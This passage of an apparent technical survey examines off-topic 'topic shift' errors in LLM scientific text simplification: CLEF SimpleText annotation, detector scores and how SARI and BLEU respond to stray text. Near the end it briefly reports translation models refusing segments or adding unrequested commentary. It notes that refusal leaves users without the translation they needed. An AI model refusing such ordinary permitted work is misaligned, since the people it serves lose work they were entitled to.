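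Even without seeing the prompts, annotators could detect some carry-over by sorting the outputs by run. If a run used one fixed example about drones, drones might turn up in its simplifications of several unrelated abstracts. An annotator would suspect the prompt after seeing five such sentences, but might take a single one for a hallucination.

### Off-prompt text in news stories

When annotators do see the prompt and are thoroughly trained, they seem to agree better. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) gave several models the first sentence of a news article and had each write the next paragraph. Annotators then marked words and passages that had any of ten kinds of problem. One of these, "off-prompt", covers text that is unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicts it. In one example, the opening is "Dogs are the new kids" and the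 continuation is about how rarely people visit the dentist.

The annotators were crowd workers who had to score at least 90 out of 100 on a paid training task. Ten of them read each paragraph, without knowing whether a model or a person had written it. The researchers compared each annotator's marks with the combined marks of the other nine:

- Precision for off-prompt text was 0.88, so when one annotator marked a word as off-prompt, at least one of the others had usually done so too.
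- Recall was 0.31, so a single annotator found less than a third of what the other nine had marked between them.

Of the words that at least one person marked as off-prompt, 61% were marked by at least two. This was the highest share of any error type, compared with 12% for factual errors that could be checked in an encyclopedia. It is also much higher than the 2 in 10 in the worked example, but that comparison is unfair because it is more likely that someone else marks the same word when there are nine other people than when there is only one.

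If annotators of simplifications behave similarly, a single annotator's topic shift label is fairly trustworthy, but a missing label is only weak evidence that the topic did not shift. The 2025 collection has one annotator per sentence, so its 152 topic shifts would then be an undercount. However, recall may also be low because the combined marks of nine people include all their false alarms, which no one else should be expected to mark. Annotators reported Off-prompt more often than any other error in paragraphs written by journalists, and Dou and colleagues suspect that it has a higher rate of false positives than other errors.

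The off-prompt label is also hard to apply when a text shifts to a related subject. In one continuation, a story about a possible Apple car moves on to CarPlay, Apple's software for cars. Dou and colleagues marked this as off-prompt, commenting that CarPlay "is also about cars" but isn't relevant. By that standard, the drone output would be off topic, but the 2025 taxonomy's formula doesn't settle whether it is.

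These results apply only partly to simplification. The model was given a single sentence to continue, with no instruction or worked example, so the annotators never had to identify which part of the prompt the stray text came from. The off-prompt category also included contradictions of the prompt, whereas the 2025 taxonomy would call a contradiction of the source a faithfulness hallucination.

### A stricter threshold for topic shift

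In their study of a Swedish language model, Kalpakchi and Boye had people look for topic shifts, in addition to the automatic check on genre codes. Their guidelines define a topic shift as a text that is "largely unrelated to the starting phrase". This definition is much stricter than the one in the 2025 taxonomy, which counts even a single stray remark after a good answer.

The higher threshold is probably easier to apply, because annotators judge only the text as a whole. But it would miss most of the short introductions and closing offers that make up much of the task commentary.

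Kalpakchi and Boye themselves annotated 384 texts, a quarter written by GPT-3 and the rest by their own model with three different settings. They saw the starting phrase but not which model had written the text. They found no topic shifts in GPT-3's texts. In their own model's texts, topic shifts became more common as they increased the repetition penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing words. This makes sense, since it is hard to stay on a subject without repeating its key words.

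The two researchers divided the texts between them, so there are no independent judgements of the same text to compare, and agreement can't be calculated. They discussed difficult cases and revised their annotations, which should have made their standards more alike. That is a reasonable way for a small team to get consistent labels, but it can't show whether other people would apply the definition the same way.

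## How programs detect and classify off-topic text

Programs can check far more sentences than annotators can. At SimpleText, they have been used for detection, which means flagging a sentence that contains something it shouldn't, and classification, which means naming the error. Published scores are much higher for detection than for classification, but a program could easily reach many of the high scores without detecting anything.

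### F1, AUROC and AUPRC

Researchers mostly report three scores. Suppose two of ten sentences are topic shifts. A detector gives each sentence a number for how likely it is to be a topic shift, and the two real ones rank first and fourth.

F1 needs a cut-off. It combines precision ($P$), the share of flagged sentences that really have the error, with recall ($R$), the share of sentences with the error that the detector flags:

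$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Only one of the top three sentences is a topic shift, so if the developer flags all three, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4.

AUROC uses the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sentence with the error ranks above a randomly chosen sentence without it. The example has 16 pairs of one sentence with the error and one without, and the detector ranks 14 of them correctly, so AUROC is 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, no matter how rare the error is.

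AUPRC also uses the whole ranking, but it measures precision. A common way to calculate it is to go down the list and average the precision at each real topic shift. Precision is 1/1 at the first sentence and 2/4 at the fourth, so AUPRC is 0.75. Guessing gives roughly the base rate, the share of sentences that have the error (0.2 here). An AUPRC of 0.15 would be poor in this example but fairly informative for an error found in one sentence in a hundred.

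### Detection from the generated text alone

The SimpleText organisers set up a detection task for 2025, Task 2.1, because nearly half of the 2024 submissions contained whole spurious sentences for at least a tenth of their inputs. Teams had to decide whether a generated sentence was spurious, with the source abstract (sourced detection) or without it (post-hoc detection).

The labels came from the 10% rule for unmatched tokens, which made 3,006 of the 3,336 sentences in the post-hoc test set (90.1%) spurious. A system that called every sentence spurious would therefore have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.901:

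$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.901 \times 1}{0.901 + 1} \approx 0.948.$$

The best post-hoc systems had an F1 of 0.95. One of them, described in *DUTH at CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track* (Arampatzis and Arampatzis, 2025), represented each sentence by how often each of 3,000 words appeared in it, and classified the sentence with Extra Trees, a method that combines many randomised decision trees. To three decimals, its F1 was 0.948, the same score a system would get by labelling every sentence spurious.

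AUROC is more informative. Teams submitted only a yes or no for each sentence, so AUROC here is the average of the share of spurious sentences that a system flagged and the share of other sentences that it left unflagged. The last column below shows the second share, calculated from the published recall and AUROC.

| Post-hoc system | F1 | Recall | AUROC | Non-spurious sentences left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
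| Call everything spurious | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| SINAI team, "basic-prefilter-all-true" | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.55 | about 10% |
| Extra Trees on word frequencies | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.62 | about 27% |
| Fine-tuned BERT classifier | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.64 | about 31% |
| Logistic regression on word features | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | about 61% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.52 | about 83% |

The systems with the highest F1 wrongly flagged most of the acceptable sentences. Logistic regression separated spurious sentences from acceptable ones better than any of these systems, but it ranked lower because it missed more of the spurious sentences, which were very common. In the CLEF 2025 overview, Vendeville and colleagues treat the post-hoc results as encouraging. They acknowledge that the imbalance between the labels may explain part of these results, but it probably explains most of them.

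The BERT classifier in the table comes from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025), which also describes an ensemble that combines the classifier with three other signals: similarity to source text, the output of an entailment model (which predicts whether one text supports or contradicts another), and a large language model's classification. In the post-hoc setting, the ensemble still used source text. For each sentence, it retrieved the five most similar passages from the collection of source abstracts and gave them to the other components. It did no better than the BERT classifier, which received only the sentence.

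GPT-4o made the opposite error, flagging only 21% of the spurious sentences. Vendeville and colleagues had asked it whether a simplified text was likely to misrepresent facts or add information "not supported by scientific content". A model's remark about its own answer doesn't clearly do either. In a record from this run, printed in the overview to show the submission format, GPT-4o marked the sentence beginning "I explained the complex terms directly" as not spurious. A person would recognise this sentence as task commentary without seeing the source.

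### Detection with the source

Scores rose sharply when detectors had access to the source. Largey and colleagues achieved the best F1, 0.99, with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and outputs one judgement about the pair. They trained it on abstracts paired with generated sentences. Its AUROC was 0.95, and it left about 91% of non-spurious sentences unflagged. It outperformed the post-hoc systems.

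But the task was to predict labels that a program had computed from the same two texts. A model given both texts can do well by learning to estimate how many words are new, whether or not they change the meaning. A rule-based run from the SINAI team had an even higher AUROC, 0.98, but according to the overview, its rules exploited features or artefacts of the data and the task setup.

The labels are often hard to defend as judgements about content. Largey and colleagues print two generated sentences for an abstract on measures of fairness. "Fairness is not ensured" is labelled spurious, while "Instantaneous fairness property has not been captured", which is copied from the abstract, is not. The first is a loose and perhaps misleading paraphrase, but hardly an invention. One unmatched token is enough to label any sentence of fewer than ten tokens spurious.

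The taxonomy's model answer would probably fail too. It reads "Current academic and industrial research is interested in autonomous vehicles", and three of its ten words ("current", "is" and "interested") are not in the source sentence. With exact matching, that is 30%, and the limit is 10%.

This may help explain why language models did badly when asked about meaning. Largey and colleagues gave three small models the abstract and the sentence, and asked whether the sentence distorted the abstract or introduced unsupported ideas. The models' majority vote had an F1 of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.10, so they evidently flagged almost nothing. A fault in how the program read the answers could also produce such extreme scores. GPT-4o, given a similar question and the source, reached a recall of 0.71.

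Marturi and Elwazzan's entailment model also did poorly by itself. It flagged only 31% of the sentences labelled spurious using entailment, and 12% using contradiction. They attribute this to the model's sensitivity to phrasing and lack of context. Another possible reason is that many of the "spurious" sentences were faithful paraphrases, which an entailment model should accept.

None of the scores is for topic shift alone. If topic shifts were as common in the sourced test set as in the collection that annotators labelled (5.7%), they would make up about 190 of its 3,379 sentences, and a detector could miss all of them and still have a recall of about 0.94.

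### Existing metrics on topic shift

The most direct evidence on topic shift comes from the paper that introduced the taxonomy, in which Vendeville and colleagues tested how well six existing metrics, most of them designed to find factual errors, ranked the sentences that annotators had labelled. The base rate for topic shift is 0.057.

| Metric | What it relies on | AUPRC for topic shift | Relative to base rate |
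|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | A classifier trained on synthetic summaries | 0.150 | 2.6 times |
| FEQA | Generated questions and answers | 0.062 | 1.1 times |
| FactAcc | Named entities and the relations between them | 0.057 | 1.0 times |
| QAGS | Generated questions and answers | 0.057 | 1.0 times |
| LENS | A model trained on human ratings of simplifications | 0.049 | 0.8 times |
| BERTScore | Similarity between word representations | 0.031 | 0.5 times |

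Only FactCC is clearly better than guessing. It is still a weak detector, with an AUPRC of 0.15, or an average precision of about one in seven. Relative to the base rates, it did better on topic shift and on prompt misalignment (3.3 times) than on faithfulness hallucinations (1.3 times), although it was designed to check factual consistency. It seems to detect text that doesn't belong more easily than text that subtly contradicts its source.

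The other metrics may have had too little content to check. A definition of simplification contains no names of people, places or organisations, so a method based on named entities may find nothing to compare. This explanation is a guess, because Vendeville and colleagues report scores but not the individual decisions.

### Was BERTScore read in the wrong direction?

BERTScore was also the weakest metric at telling sentences with any error from those with none. Its AUROC was 0.23, which means that sentences with errors ranked below sentences without them 77% of the time. This is quite a strong pattern, since a metric with no ability would score about 0.5, although Vendeville and colleagues conclude that BERTScore's ability to rank errors is limited.

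BERTScore's result of 0.23 is probably low because the evaluation treated a high score as a sign of error. A high BERTScore means that two texts are similar, which is normally a good sign, so this would put the worst outputs at the bottom of the ranking. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.23 into 0.77, ahead of FactCC's 0.68.

The results for individual error types support this. BERTScore is below the base rate for 13 of the 14 types. The exception is minor punctuation and grammar errors, where it scores 0.137 against a base rate of 0.091. A sentence with only a punctuation error can be nearly identical to its source, so it would have a high similarity score, and an evaluation that wrongly treats high similarity as a sign of error would flag it correctly.

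The published figures don't show whether a reversed BERTScore is a good detector of topic shift, though off-topic text should be unlike its source. The reported AUPRC for format misalignment is 0.006, but with 47 cases among 2,659 sentences, even the worst possible ranking would give about 0.009. The BERTScore figures must therefore cover a different set of sentences or contain some other mistake, and the base rate of topic shift in that set is unknown. Anyone with the released labels could test the reversed score by recalculating the results in both directions.

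Even if similarity to the source worked well for detecting errors, it could not classify them. Low similarity could indicate off-topic text, but it is also found in random strings of words, many hallucinations, and most outputs that answer a question no one asked.

### Classifying the error in 2025

In Task 2.2, systems had to mark which of the taxonomy's 14 errors each simplified sentence contained. They were tested on the 2,659 human-labelled sentences. Marturi and Elwazzan's ensemble had the best F1 for information errors, the category that includes topic shift, at 0.301. It scored 0.763 at recognising sentences with no error.

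Whether the winning F1 of 0.301 is a good score depends on how the organisers calculated it. The CLEF 2025 overview by Vendeville and colleagues describes a single score for the whole category, where a sentence counts as positive if it has any of the three information errors. About 19% of sentences do, so marking every sentence would give an F1 of 0.32, slightly better than the winning system. However, the overview's results table lists an AUPRC of 0.064 for systems that found no information errors. That is close to the average frequency of the three errors (6.7%) and far from 19%, which suggests that the AUPRC is an average over the three errors. If the F1 scores are too, marking every sentence would give only about 0.12, and 0.301 would be a modest success.

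In either case, the score cannot be split into its parts. The overview gives no figure for topic shift in Task 2.2 and reports only that many systems scored near zero on rarer errors such as this one.

The training data is one likely reason. The organisers provided 42,392 synthetic examples. They took simplifications without errors and used algorithms and language models to insert an error of a chosen type. This avoids much manual labelling. But an inserted topic shift may not resemble a real one, which depends on the prompt and how the model misread it, so a classifier may learn to recognise how the organisers' tools write off-topic text.

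The ranking of the systems fits this explanation. In the detection task, where the training sentences were real outputs labelled by the same rule as the test sentences, small trained classifiers beat large models with prompts. For information errors in Task 2.2, the order was reversed:

| System | How it learned the task | F1 for information errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and Llama 3.3 70B combined | Synthetic examples and a prompt | 0.301 |
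| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 0.250 |
| MPNet | Synthetic examples | 0.150 |
| RoBERTa | Synthetic examples | 0.114 |

Model size also matters. The much smaller language models that Largey and colleagues prompted scored between 0.116 and 0.171, about the same as the trained classifiers. Overlapping labels also limit every system. Annotators barely agreed on information errors, so even a system that applied the definitions perfectly would disagree with many of the labels.

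### When a prompt changes the definitions

A language model that classifies errors from a prompt can only apply the definitions in that prompt. Marturi and Elwazzan wrote one line for each error, and several of the lines differ from the taxonomy:

| Error | Meaning in the 2025 taxonomy | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | A random string of words or numbers | "contains unrelated content" |
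| Prompt misalignment | Stray tags, or another question, source text or answer | "ignores the intent or task of simplification" |
| Faithfulness hallucination | A contradiction of the source | "not supported by the source" |
| Topic shift | Content from the task or the prompt's example | "shifts to a different topic" |
| Out-of-scope generation | An opinion, a question, a translation or more information | "includes irrelevant elaborations" |

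The output discussed earlier defines simplification, although its source is about autonomous vehicles. Topic shift is the natural label for it under the taxonomy, but it fits all five rows in the prompt: it is unrelated content, ignores the task, lacks support in the source, is on a different topic, and is an irrelevant elaboration. Llama could choose any of these rows and still be following its instructions.

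The change to random generation is the most serious, because that error belongs to the fluency category. If Llama classified the definition of simplification only as random generation, the evaluation would count a false alarm for fluency and a miss for information. The prompt's only worked example shows a syntax error, so it doesn't help.

The ensemble may have corrected some of this. A small neural network made its final decisions from Llama's answers and a trained classifier's probabilities. If Llama regularly used "random generation" for off-topic text, the network could learn to map that answer to the organisers' label. This might partly explain why the combination did better than Llama alone.

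By contrast, Vendeville and colleagues gave GPT-4o the taxonomy's own definitions. GPT-4o had the best F1 of any system for fluency errors (0.322, against 0.282 for Llama) but did slightly worse than Llama on information errors. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the wording of the definitions. GPT-4o's prompt also had a confusing example that counts changing "The cat chattered" to "The cat meowed" as a syntax error, although both sentences are grammatical. A fair test would compare one model's answers on the same sentences under each set of definitions.

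### Detection and classification in 2026

*CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)*, the organisers' plan for the following year, kept the task of identifying and avoiding hallucination. Systems now received a source text with all the sentences generated from it and labelled each sentence using the new scheme of five error types.

Condrey built two kinds of detector for the task. One uses decision trees and more than 70 measured features of each sentence. The features most relevant to topic shift fall into five groups:

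- **Text patterns.** The program searches for the leaked labels and chatbot phrases described earlier.
- **Novelty.** The program measures what share of a sentence's tokens do not occur in the source, and how long the longest matching run of tokens is.
- **Position.** Errors tend to cluster towards the end of an output, so the program records where the sentence stands.
- **Entailment.** A small entailment model estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence.
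- **Persistence.** The program records how novel the surrounding sentences are, how long the current run of novel sentences is, and how far back the first very novel sentence was.

The novelty feature handles the taxonomy's examples much better than the 2025 labelling rule. The good simplification of the vehicle sentence has a novelty of 0.3. The definition of simplification scores 0.7 because 14 of its 20 words are not in the source, and the six shared words are ones like "the" and "of". The drone sentence scores 1.0. Condrey's persistence features count a sentence as part of a novel run only if its novelty is above 0.3, and as very novel only if it is above 0.5. Both topic shifts would therefore count as very novel, while the good simplification would not count as part of a novel run.

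Persistence should help most when a model leaves the subject and stays off it. It is less useful for a line such as "Here's the simplified sentence:", which comes at the start and is followed by normal text. The program finds such lines mainly by matching text patterns. Condrey lists the eight most important features for classifying the error type, with novelty and overlap with the source first. The text patterns are not on that list, which could be because leaked instructions are rare in the data.

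The other detector is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model that had already learned to judge entailment. It reads a generated sentence together with the most relevant source sentence, and Condrey trained it on 350,000 labelled pairs. This model, and not the system with the text patterns, produced the main detection result:

| System | F1 in development | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|
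| Decision trees, 67 features | 0.865 | 0.698 |
| With sentence similarity added | 0.878 | 0.713 |
| With 128 features | 0.879 | 0.723 |
| Blended with a word-frequency model | 0.885 | 0.720 |
| DeBERTa, one pass through the training data | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| DeBERTa, two and a half passes | 0.922 | 0.808 |

These F1 scores are for whole documents, and a document counts as faulty if any sentence in it is. Each score is a macro average, the mean of the F1 for faulty documents and the F1 for clean ones. A program that called every document faulty would score at most 0.5, so 0.808 is much better evidence of real detection than the 0.95 from 2025. The best team, AIIR Lab, reached 0.820.

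All of Condrey's systems scored much lower on the test set than in development, by about 0.16 for the feature-based systems and 0.11 for the final DeBERTa. Blending in word frequencies raised the development score but slightly lowered the test score. This suggests that the systems had partly learned patterns specific to the development data, such as the habits of particular simplification models. A developer who uses such a detector for a new model can expect a similar drop, so it is worth checking a sample by hand.

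Condrey's best submission identified the error type with an accuracy of 0.804, and AIIR Lab's with 0.827. Accuracy is a weak measure here because, as Condrey notes, "None" is by far the most common label. If 70% of sentences had no error, for instance, a system that never reported one would have an accuracy of 0.70.

Condrey does not publish scores for each type, which would show how well the systems recognise the kinds of text that used to count as topic shift. These scores may be low, because Condrey's decision trees tended to miss rare types, including leaked instructions, the type closest to much task commentary. To compensate, Condrey raised the estimated probabilities of individual types until the average F1 over all types was highest, accepting a small loss of accuracy. That was a sensible choice for finding rare errors, but Condrey has not published its effect on leaked instructions.

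### Comparing an output with the source, instruction and example

None of these detectors compares an output with anything other than its source. They can show at best that a sentence is unsupported, not where its content came from. To tell whether the content came from the task instructions, came from the example, or was invented, a program would also have to compare the output with each of the other parts of the prompt separately.

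The drone sentence, in which UAVs learn to fly through a city by copying an expert pilot, is a good test. It has 18 words, and the simplest comparison counts how many of them occur in each part of the prompt:

1. **Source.** None of the 18 words occurs in the sentence about autonomous vehicles. The output is unsupported.
2. **Instruction.** None of them occurs in "Simplify the following document" either. The output is not about the task.
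3. **Example.** 14 of them occur in the example's input or answer, including "imitation", "expert" and "pilot". The content almost certainly came from there.

The same count for three other outputs shows where the method works and where it is not enough on its own. The blended sentence is the earlier invented example, "Researchers are interested in autonomous vehicles that learn from an expert pilot."

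| Output | Words | Found in source | Found in instruction | Found in example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good simplification | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Drone sentence | 18 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Blended sentence | 12 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Definition of simplification | 20 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The blended sentence is hard to classify because its two halves come from different texts. The program would have to split it into separate claims, much as the taxonomy does with its facts. It could then match the interest in autonomous vehicles to the source and the learning from an expert pilot to the example.

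The definition of simplification is harder to classify. It shares more words with the source than with the instruction, and all the matches are common words such as "in" and "the". A program that requires exact matches would miss the decisive link between "simplify" and "simplification". An entailment model would not help compare the definition with the instruction, since an instruction makes no claim that could support anything. Condrey's text patterns would work better for short remarks, and a measure of topic similarity for longer explanations.

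An entailment model is very well suited to comparing the output with the example, because the example's input supports the claim that someone proposes a way for drones to learn from an expert pilot, however the output words it. The program could run the same model twice, first with the source as the supporting text and then with the example.

Like a human annotator, the program should check the source first and look for another origin only for the parts the source does not support. Otherwise, it would misclassify stock phrases that two medical reviews share as carry-over.

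### Text that the prompt supplied

Researchers can easily attribute text to the wrong origin, as a dispute about copyright shows. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned language models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book from their training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid, partly because the prompts may have supplied some of the text.

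The researchers divided each book into excerpts and used GPT-4o to summarise each one in detail. A fine-tuned model then expanded every summary 100 times in the author's style. Any run of five or more words that also occurred in the book counted as memorised. Since the summaries often contained phrases from the book, the researchers removed runs of five words that also occurred in the prompt.

Cooper objects that a model can rebuild a sentence from words scattered through the prompt. In an invented example, the prompt mentions Frodo, "his companion Sam" and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of an imaginary book. No run of five words in it occurs in the prompt, so the method counts it as memorised. Cooper claims that the method can't distinguish rearrangement from memory, not that the models only rearranged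 their prompts.

When topic shift occurs, a detector that is given only the source and the output may classify content from the example as something the model invented or remembered. Adding a check for copied phrases may not correct this. In the drone sentence and its example, 14 of the 18 words match, but the longest shared runs are three words long, such as "an expert pilot", so a test for five-word overlaps would find no connection.

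Researchers who study memorisation usually avoid chance matches by counting only those of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. This doesn't work here because many simplified sentences are shorter than that. A lower threshold would catch the drone sentence but would also flag every medical summary containing the phrase "the evidence is very uncertain".

Cooper's other recommendation, a negative control, is easier to adapt. Researchers should run the same measurement where the effect is impossible, for example on books published after the model's training, and count the matches they still get. To test for carry-over from the example in a prompt, they could compare the system's outputs with an example that was not in its prompt, taken from another team's prompt in the same field. If 12% of the unsupported statements matched the system's own example and 10% matched the other one, most of the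 matches would be stock phrases. If the figures were 12% and 1%, the system's own example would be the likely source of most of the matches.

This needs no new outputs and no human labels, but it does need the prompts, which the released SimpleText records leave out.

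## What quality scores do with off-topic text

Research teams compare simplification systems mainly by automatic scores, most of which measure how closely an output matches a human-written reference. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) describes existing measures as "blind" to extra or distorted content. The description fits SARI, the main score at SimpleText, when a long text contains a stray remark. But some scores used for translation penalise such remarks heavily.

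### The cost of a stray remark

Suppose a model's output is "Here is a much simpler version:" followed by an answer that matches the reference word for word, and none of those six words appears in the reference. Word precision, the share of output words that are also in the reference, is then 10/16 = 0.625 for a ten-word answer and 200/206 ≈ 0.97 for a 200-word answer. Word recall, the share of reference words that are also in the output, is 1 in both cases.

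BLEU is the geometric mean of the precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference. The preamble reduces BLEU from 1 to 0.58 for the short answer and to 0.97 for the long one.

SARI also takes the source into account. As Condrey describes it, SARI is the average of three F1 scores, for what the output adds to the source, keeps from it and deletes from it:

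$$\text{SARI} = \frac{F_{add} + F_{keep} + F_{del}}{3}.$$

An edit is correct if the reference makes it too. The preamble affects only $F_{add}$. If four words of the short answer are new, the output now adds ten words, of which four are correct. Precision for additions is 0.4, recall is 1, $F_{add}$ is 0.57, and SARI falls from 1 to 0.86. If the long answer has 50 different new words, SARI falls only to 0.98. (These figures use single words, while the full score also covers longer runs.)

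The score usually drops less for real outputs, because they seldom add the same words as the reference and so already have a low $F_{add}$. If $F_{add}$ is 0.06, a preamble can lower the score by at most 0.02, or 2 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

At SimpleText in 2025, the organisers merged the simplified sentences of each abstract and scored them as one document, so a single preamble barely affects the score. If the model repeats a six-word preamble before each of twenty ten-word sentences, the document has 120 stray words and word precision falls to 0.625. But SARI counts each distinct added word only once, so the 120 words count as six.

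Scores based on embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, can be even more lenient. BERTScore calculates precision by matching each word of the output with the most similar word in the reference and averaging the similarities, so an unrelated word still gets some credit. If unrelated words had a similarity of 0.5, the preamble would reduce precision to 0.81 for the short answer and 0.985 for the long one. Under the same assumption, an output entirely about something else would score around 0.5.

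Adding a readability score does not solve the problem. The 2025 simplification task at TSAR, a workshop on text simplification, combined semantic similarity with a check on the output's reading level. An off-topic remark in plain words could easily pass the reading-level check. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, 2025) also suggests that current systems are beginning to saturate existing automatic metrics.

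Developers use similar scores to choose between outputs. Condrey's system wrote five versions of each sentence and selected one with a formula that needs no reference. The largest part of the formula (weight 0.40) is the share of source words that the version keeps, which a preamble cannot lower. Another part (weight 0.25) gives full marks to versions between 55% and 85% of the source's length. If a 20-word sentence has a 14-word simplification, a six-word preamble loses marks by raising the length from 70% to 100% of the source's. The same preamble would hardly change the relative length of a simplified abstract.

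### When the whole output is off topic

If a model simplifies the example about drones instead of the source about vehicles, BLEU should be close to zero because the output shares hardly any phrases with the reference. SARI gives more credit because it counts deletions of words that the reference also deletes, and an off-topic output deletes everything in the source.

The Cochrane references used in 2025 delete about 63% of the source's words. An output that shares no words with the source would have a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1 for deletions, which makes $F_{del}$ about 0.77. Even if it scored zero for additions and kept words, its SARI would be about 26 out of 100, compared with 7.84 for an unchanged copy of the source.

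One document-level run submitted in 2025 comes close to this case. Its outputs were 4% as long as the sources and had a BLEU of 0.00, but its SARI was 33.14, just below the 33.3 that a run would get for perfect deletion and zero on SARI's other components.

At the other extreme, one run produced outputs 12 times as long as their sources, with 90% of the text added. It scored 34.61 in a separate evaluation of single sentences, where a copy of the source scored 15.01. This run and the one that deleted nearly everything were both far below the best systems, but a developer could not tell from their SARI scores that one had deleted text and the other had added it.

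Many additions are also legitimate. In a document-level run with GPT-4o, about 60% of the output was new text, and SARI was 43.37, less than two points below the best score. Bakker and colleagues note that better-scoring systems tend to insert more text, and suggest that some may be adding useful explanations of jargon. Under SARI, an explanation that is missing from the reference is scored the same way as a remark about the task, with no credit for either.

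### Runs with and without precautions

Task 2.3 at CLEF 2025 tested how scores change when teams try to prevent unsupported text. Teams submitted runs in pairs, taking special precautions against such text in only one run of each pair. Vendeville and colleagues counted the inputs for which the output had extra content at the end. SARI, BLEU and the share of the source text deleted were calculated on 217 abstracts.

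| System | Inputs with extra content | SARI | BLEU | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largey and colleagues, baseline | 394 of 9,160 sentences (4.3%) | 29.80 | 11.32 | 29% |
| Same team, prompt asks for grounded text | 17 of 9,160 (0.2%) | 40.90 | 11.60 | 53% |
| Same team, prompt and checker | 15 of 9,160 (0.2%) | 40.82 | 11.60 | 53% |
| Marturi and Elwazzan, sentence baseline | 206 of 9,160 (2.2%) | 42.98 | 6.33 | 71% |
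| Same team, revised against the source | 477 of 9,160 (5.2%) | 33.41 | 10.04 | 31% |
| Same team, document baseline | 538 of 666 documents (81%) | 42.92 | 5.32 | 75% |
| Same team, revised against the source | 504 of 666 (76%) | 42.06 | 9.89 | 59% |

SARI does not seem to penalise extra content consistently. The run with less extra content has the higher SARI in the first two comparisons, but the document-level baseline had extra content in 81% of its outputs and still scored close to the highest SARI in the table.

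SARI follows deletions more closely. It rose when Largey and colleagues' system deleted more of the source and fell both times that Marturi and Elwazzan's deleted less. (On a smaller set of 37 abstracts, the revised documents scored slightly higher than the unrevised ones, so the pattern is not perfect.)

The precautions may not explain the improvement in Largey and colleagues' scores either. Their baseline was Llama 3.1, which they had fine-tuned. The other two runs used Llama 3 without fine-tuning and also gave it the paragraph around each sentence. When they later tested Llama 3.1 without their fine-tuning, its SARI score on sentence-level simplification was 42.05, against 31.27 for the fine-tuned version. Most of the gain in SARI could therefore have come from dropping the fine-tuning.

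Their checker, the cross-encoder they had trained to detect spurious sentences, sent rejected outputs back to the model up to five times. This reduced the number of inputs with extra content only from 17 to 15, although there was little left to remove.

Marturi and Elwazzan had Llama 3.3 70B compare each simplification with its source and correct anything unsupported. For single sentences, this doubled the output from 48% to 96% of the source's length. BLEU rose and SARI fell, which they interpret as a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity. However, an unchanged copy of the source has a BLEU of 10.55, so much of the increase in BLEU may come from restoring the source's wording.

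It is less clear why the revision more than doubled the number of sentences with extra content. The model may have commented on its corrections, although it was prompted to return only the corrected text. If the reference document in the prompt was the whole abstract, the model may also have added facts from neighbouring sentences, which would count as extra even though the abstract supports them. Reading a sample of the 477 outputs would show which explanation is right.

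### What the count includes

Vendeville and colleagues used alignment to find extra content, much as the Amsterdam team did for its own outputs. They counted an input as affected if every source sentence had a match and the output still had another sentence. They call this "an imperfect proxy". Like the Amsterdam count, it misses opening remarks and doesn't separate useful definitions from remarks about the task. It may also miss an output that is a single sentence about the drone example, since the source sentence has no match and no output sentence is left over. An input is counted once whether its output has one extra sentence or ten.

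The 81% for documents also can't be compared directly with the 2.2% for sentences. The test set has about 14 sentences per document, so if 2.2% of sentences had extra content, spread at random, about 27% of documents would contain at least one such sentence. The alignment is also less reliable for long texts.

The SARI scores are based on 217 abstracts from new Cochrane reviews, while the counts are based on 666 documents that also include older Cochrane texts and abstracts from other collections. A system could therefore add text mainly to documents that its SARI score doesn't cover.

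### Why translation scores react more strongly

In translation, the scores that Briakou and colleagues studied dropped much more when models added commentary. The researchers ranked the eight WMT models again after removing every segment for which any model had refused, commented or offered alternatives.

Excluding the verbose segments improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's Czech score from 2.73 to 1.71 on MetricX-23, an automatic metric for which lower scores are better. GPT-4's score stayed almost the same (2.34 and 2.36). The exclusion also increased the number of languages in which Gemini was in the top group from two to six, out of eight.

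Human scores also changed under MQM, a common scheme for professional translation evaluation in which each error annotators mark adds penalty points. In German, Gemini's average penalty fell from 2.20 to 1.36, while GPT-4's stayed at about 1.6. Annotators had labelled verbose outputs mostly as additions, omissions or non-translations, which carried penalties of 5 to 25 points. Similar outputs could therefore receive very different penalties depending on the label.

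Text length probably explains some of the contrast with SARI. WMT scores segments separately, and some are posts of one or two words, so a note about possible meanings can be many times longer than the translation. SimpleText scores whole abstracts, so a note of the same length is a small part of the scored text.

Briakou and colleagues conclude that current evaluation unfairly penalises verbose models. Their conclusion is convincing when a model adds a helpful note to a correct translation, but less so when it refuses and leaves the user without a translation.

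Excluding verbose segments also favours Gemini, the most verbose model, because it removes many of the segments on which Gemini failed to give a plain translation. Errors that other models made on the remaining segments still count. The remaining results are useful for judging the quality of Gemini's plain translations, but they overstate how well it would serve someone who needs every segment translated.

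### Language models as judges

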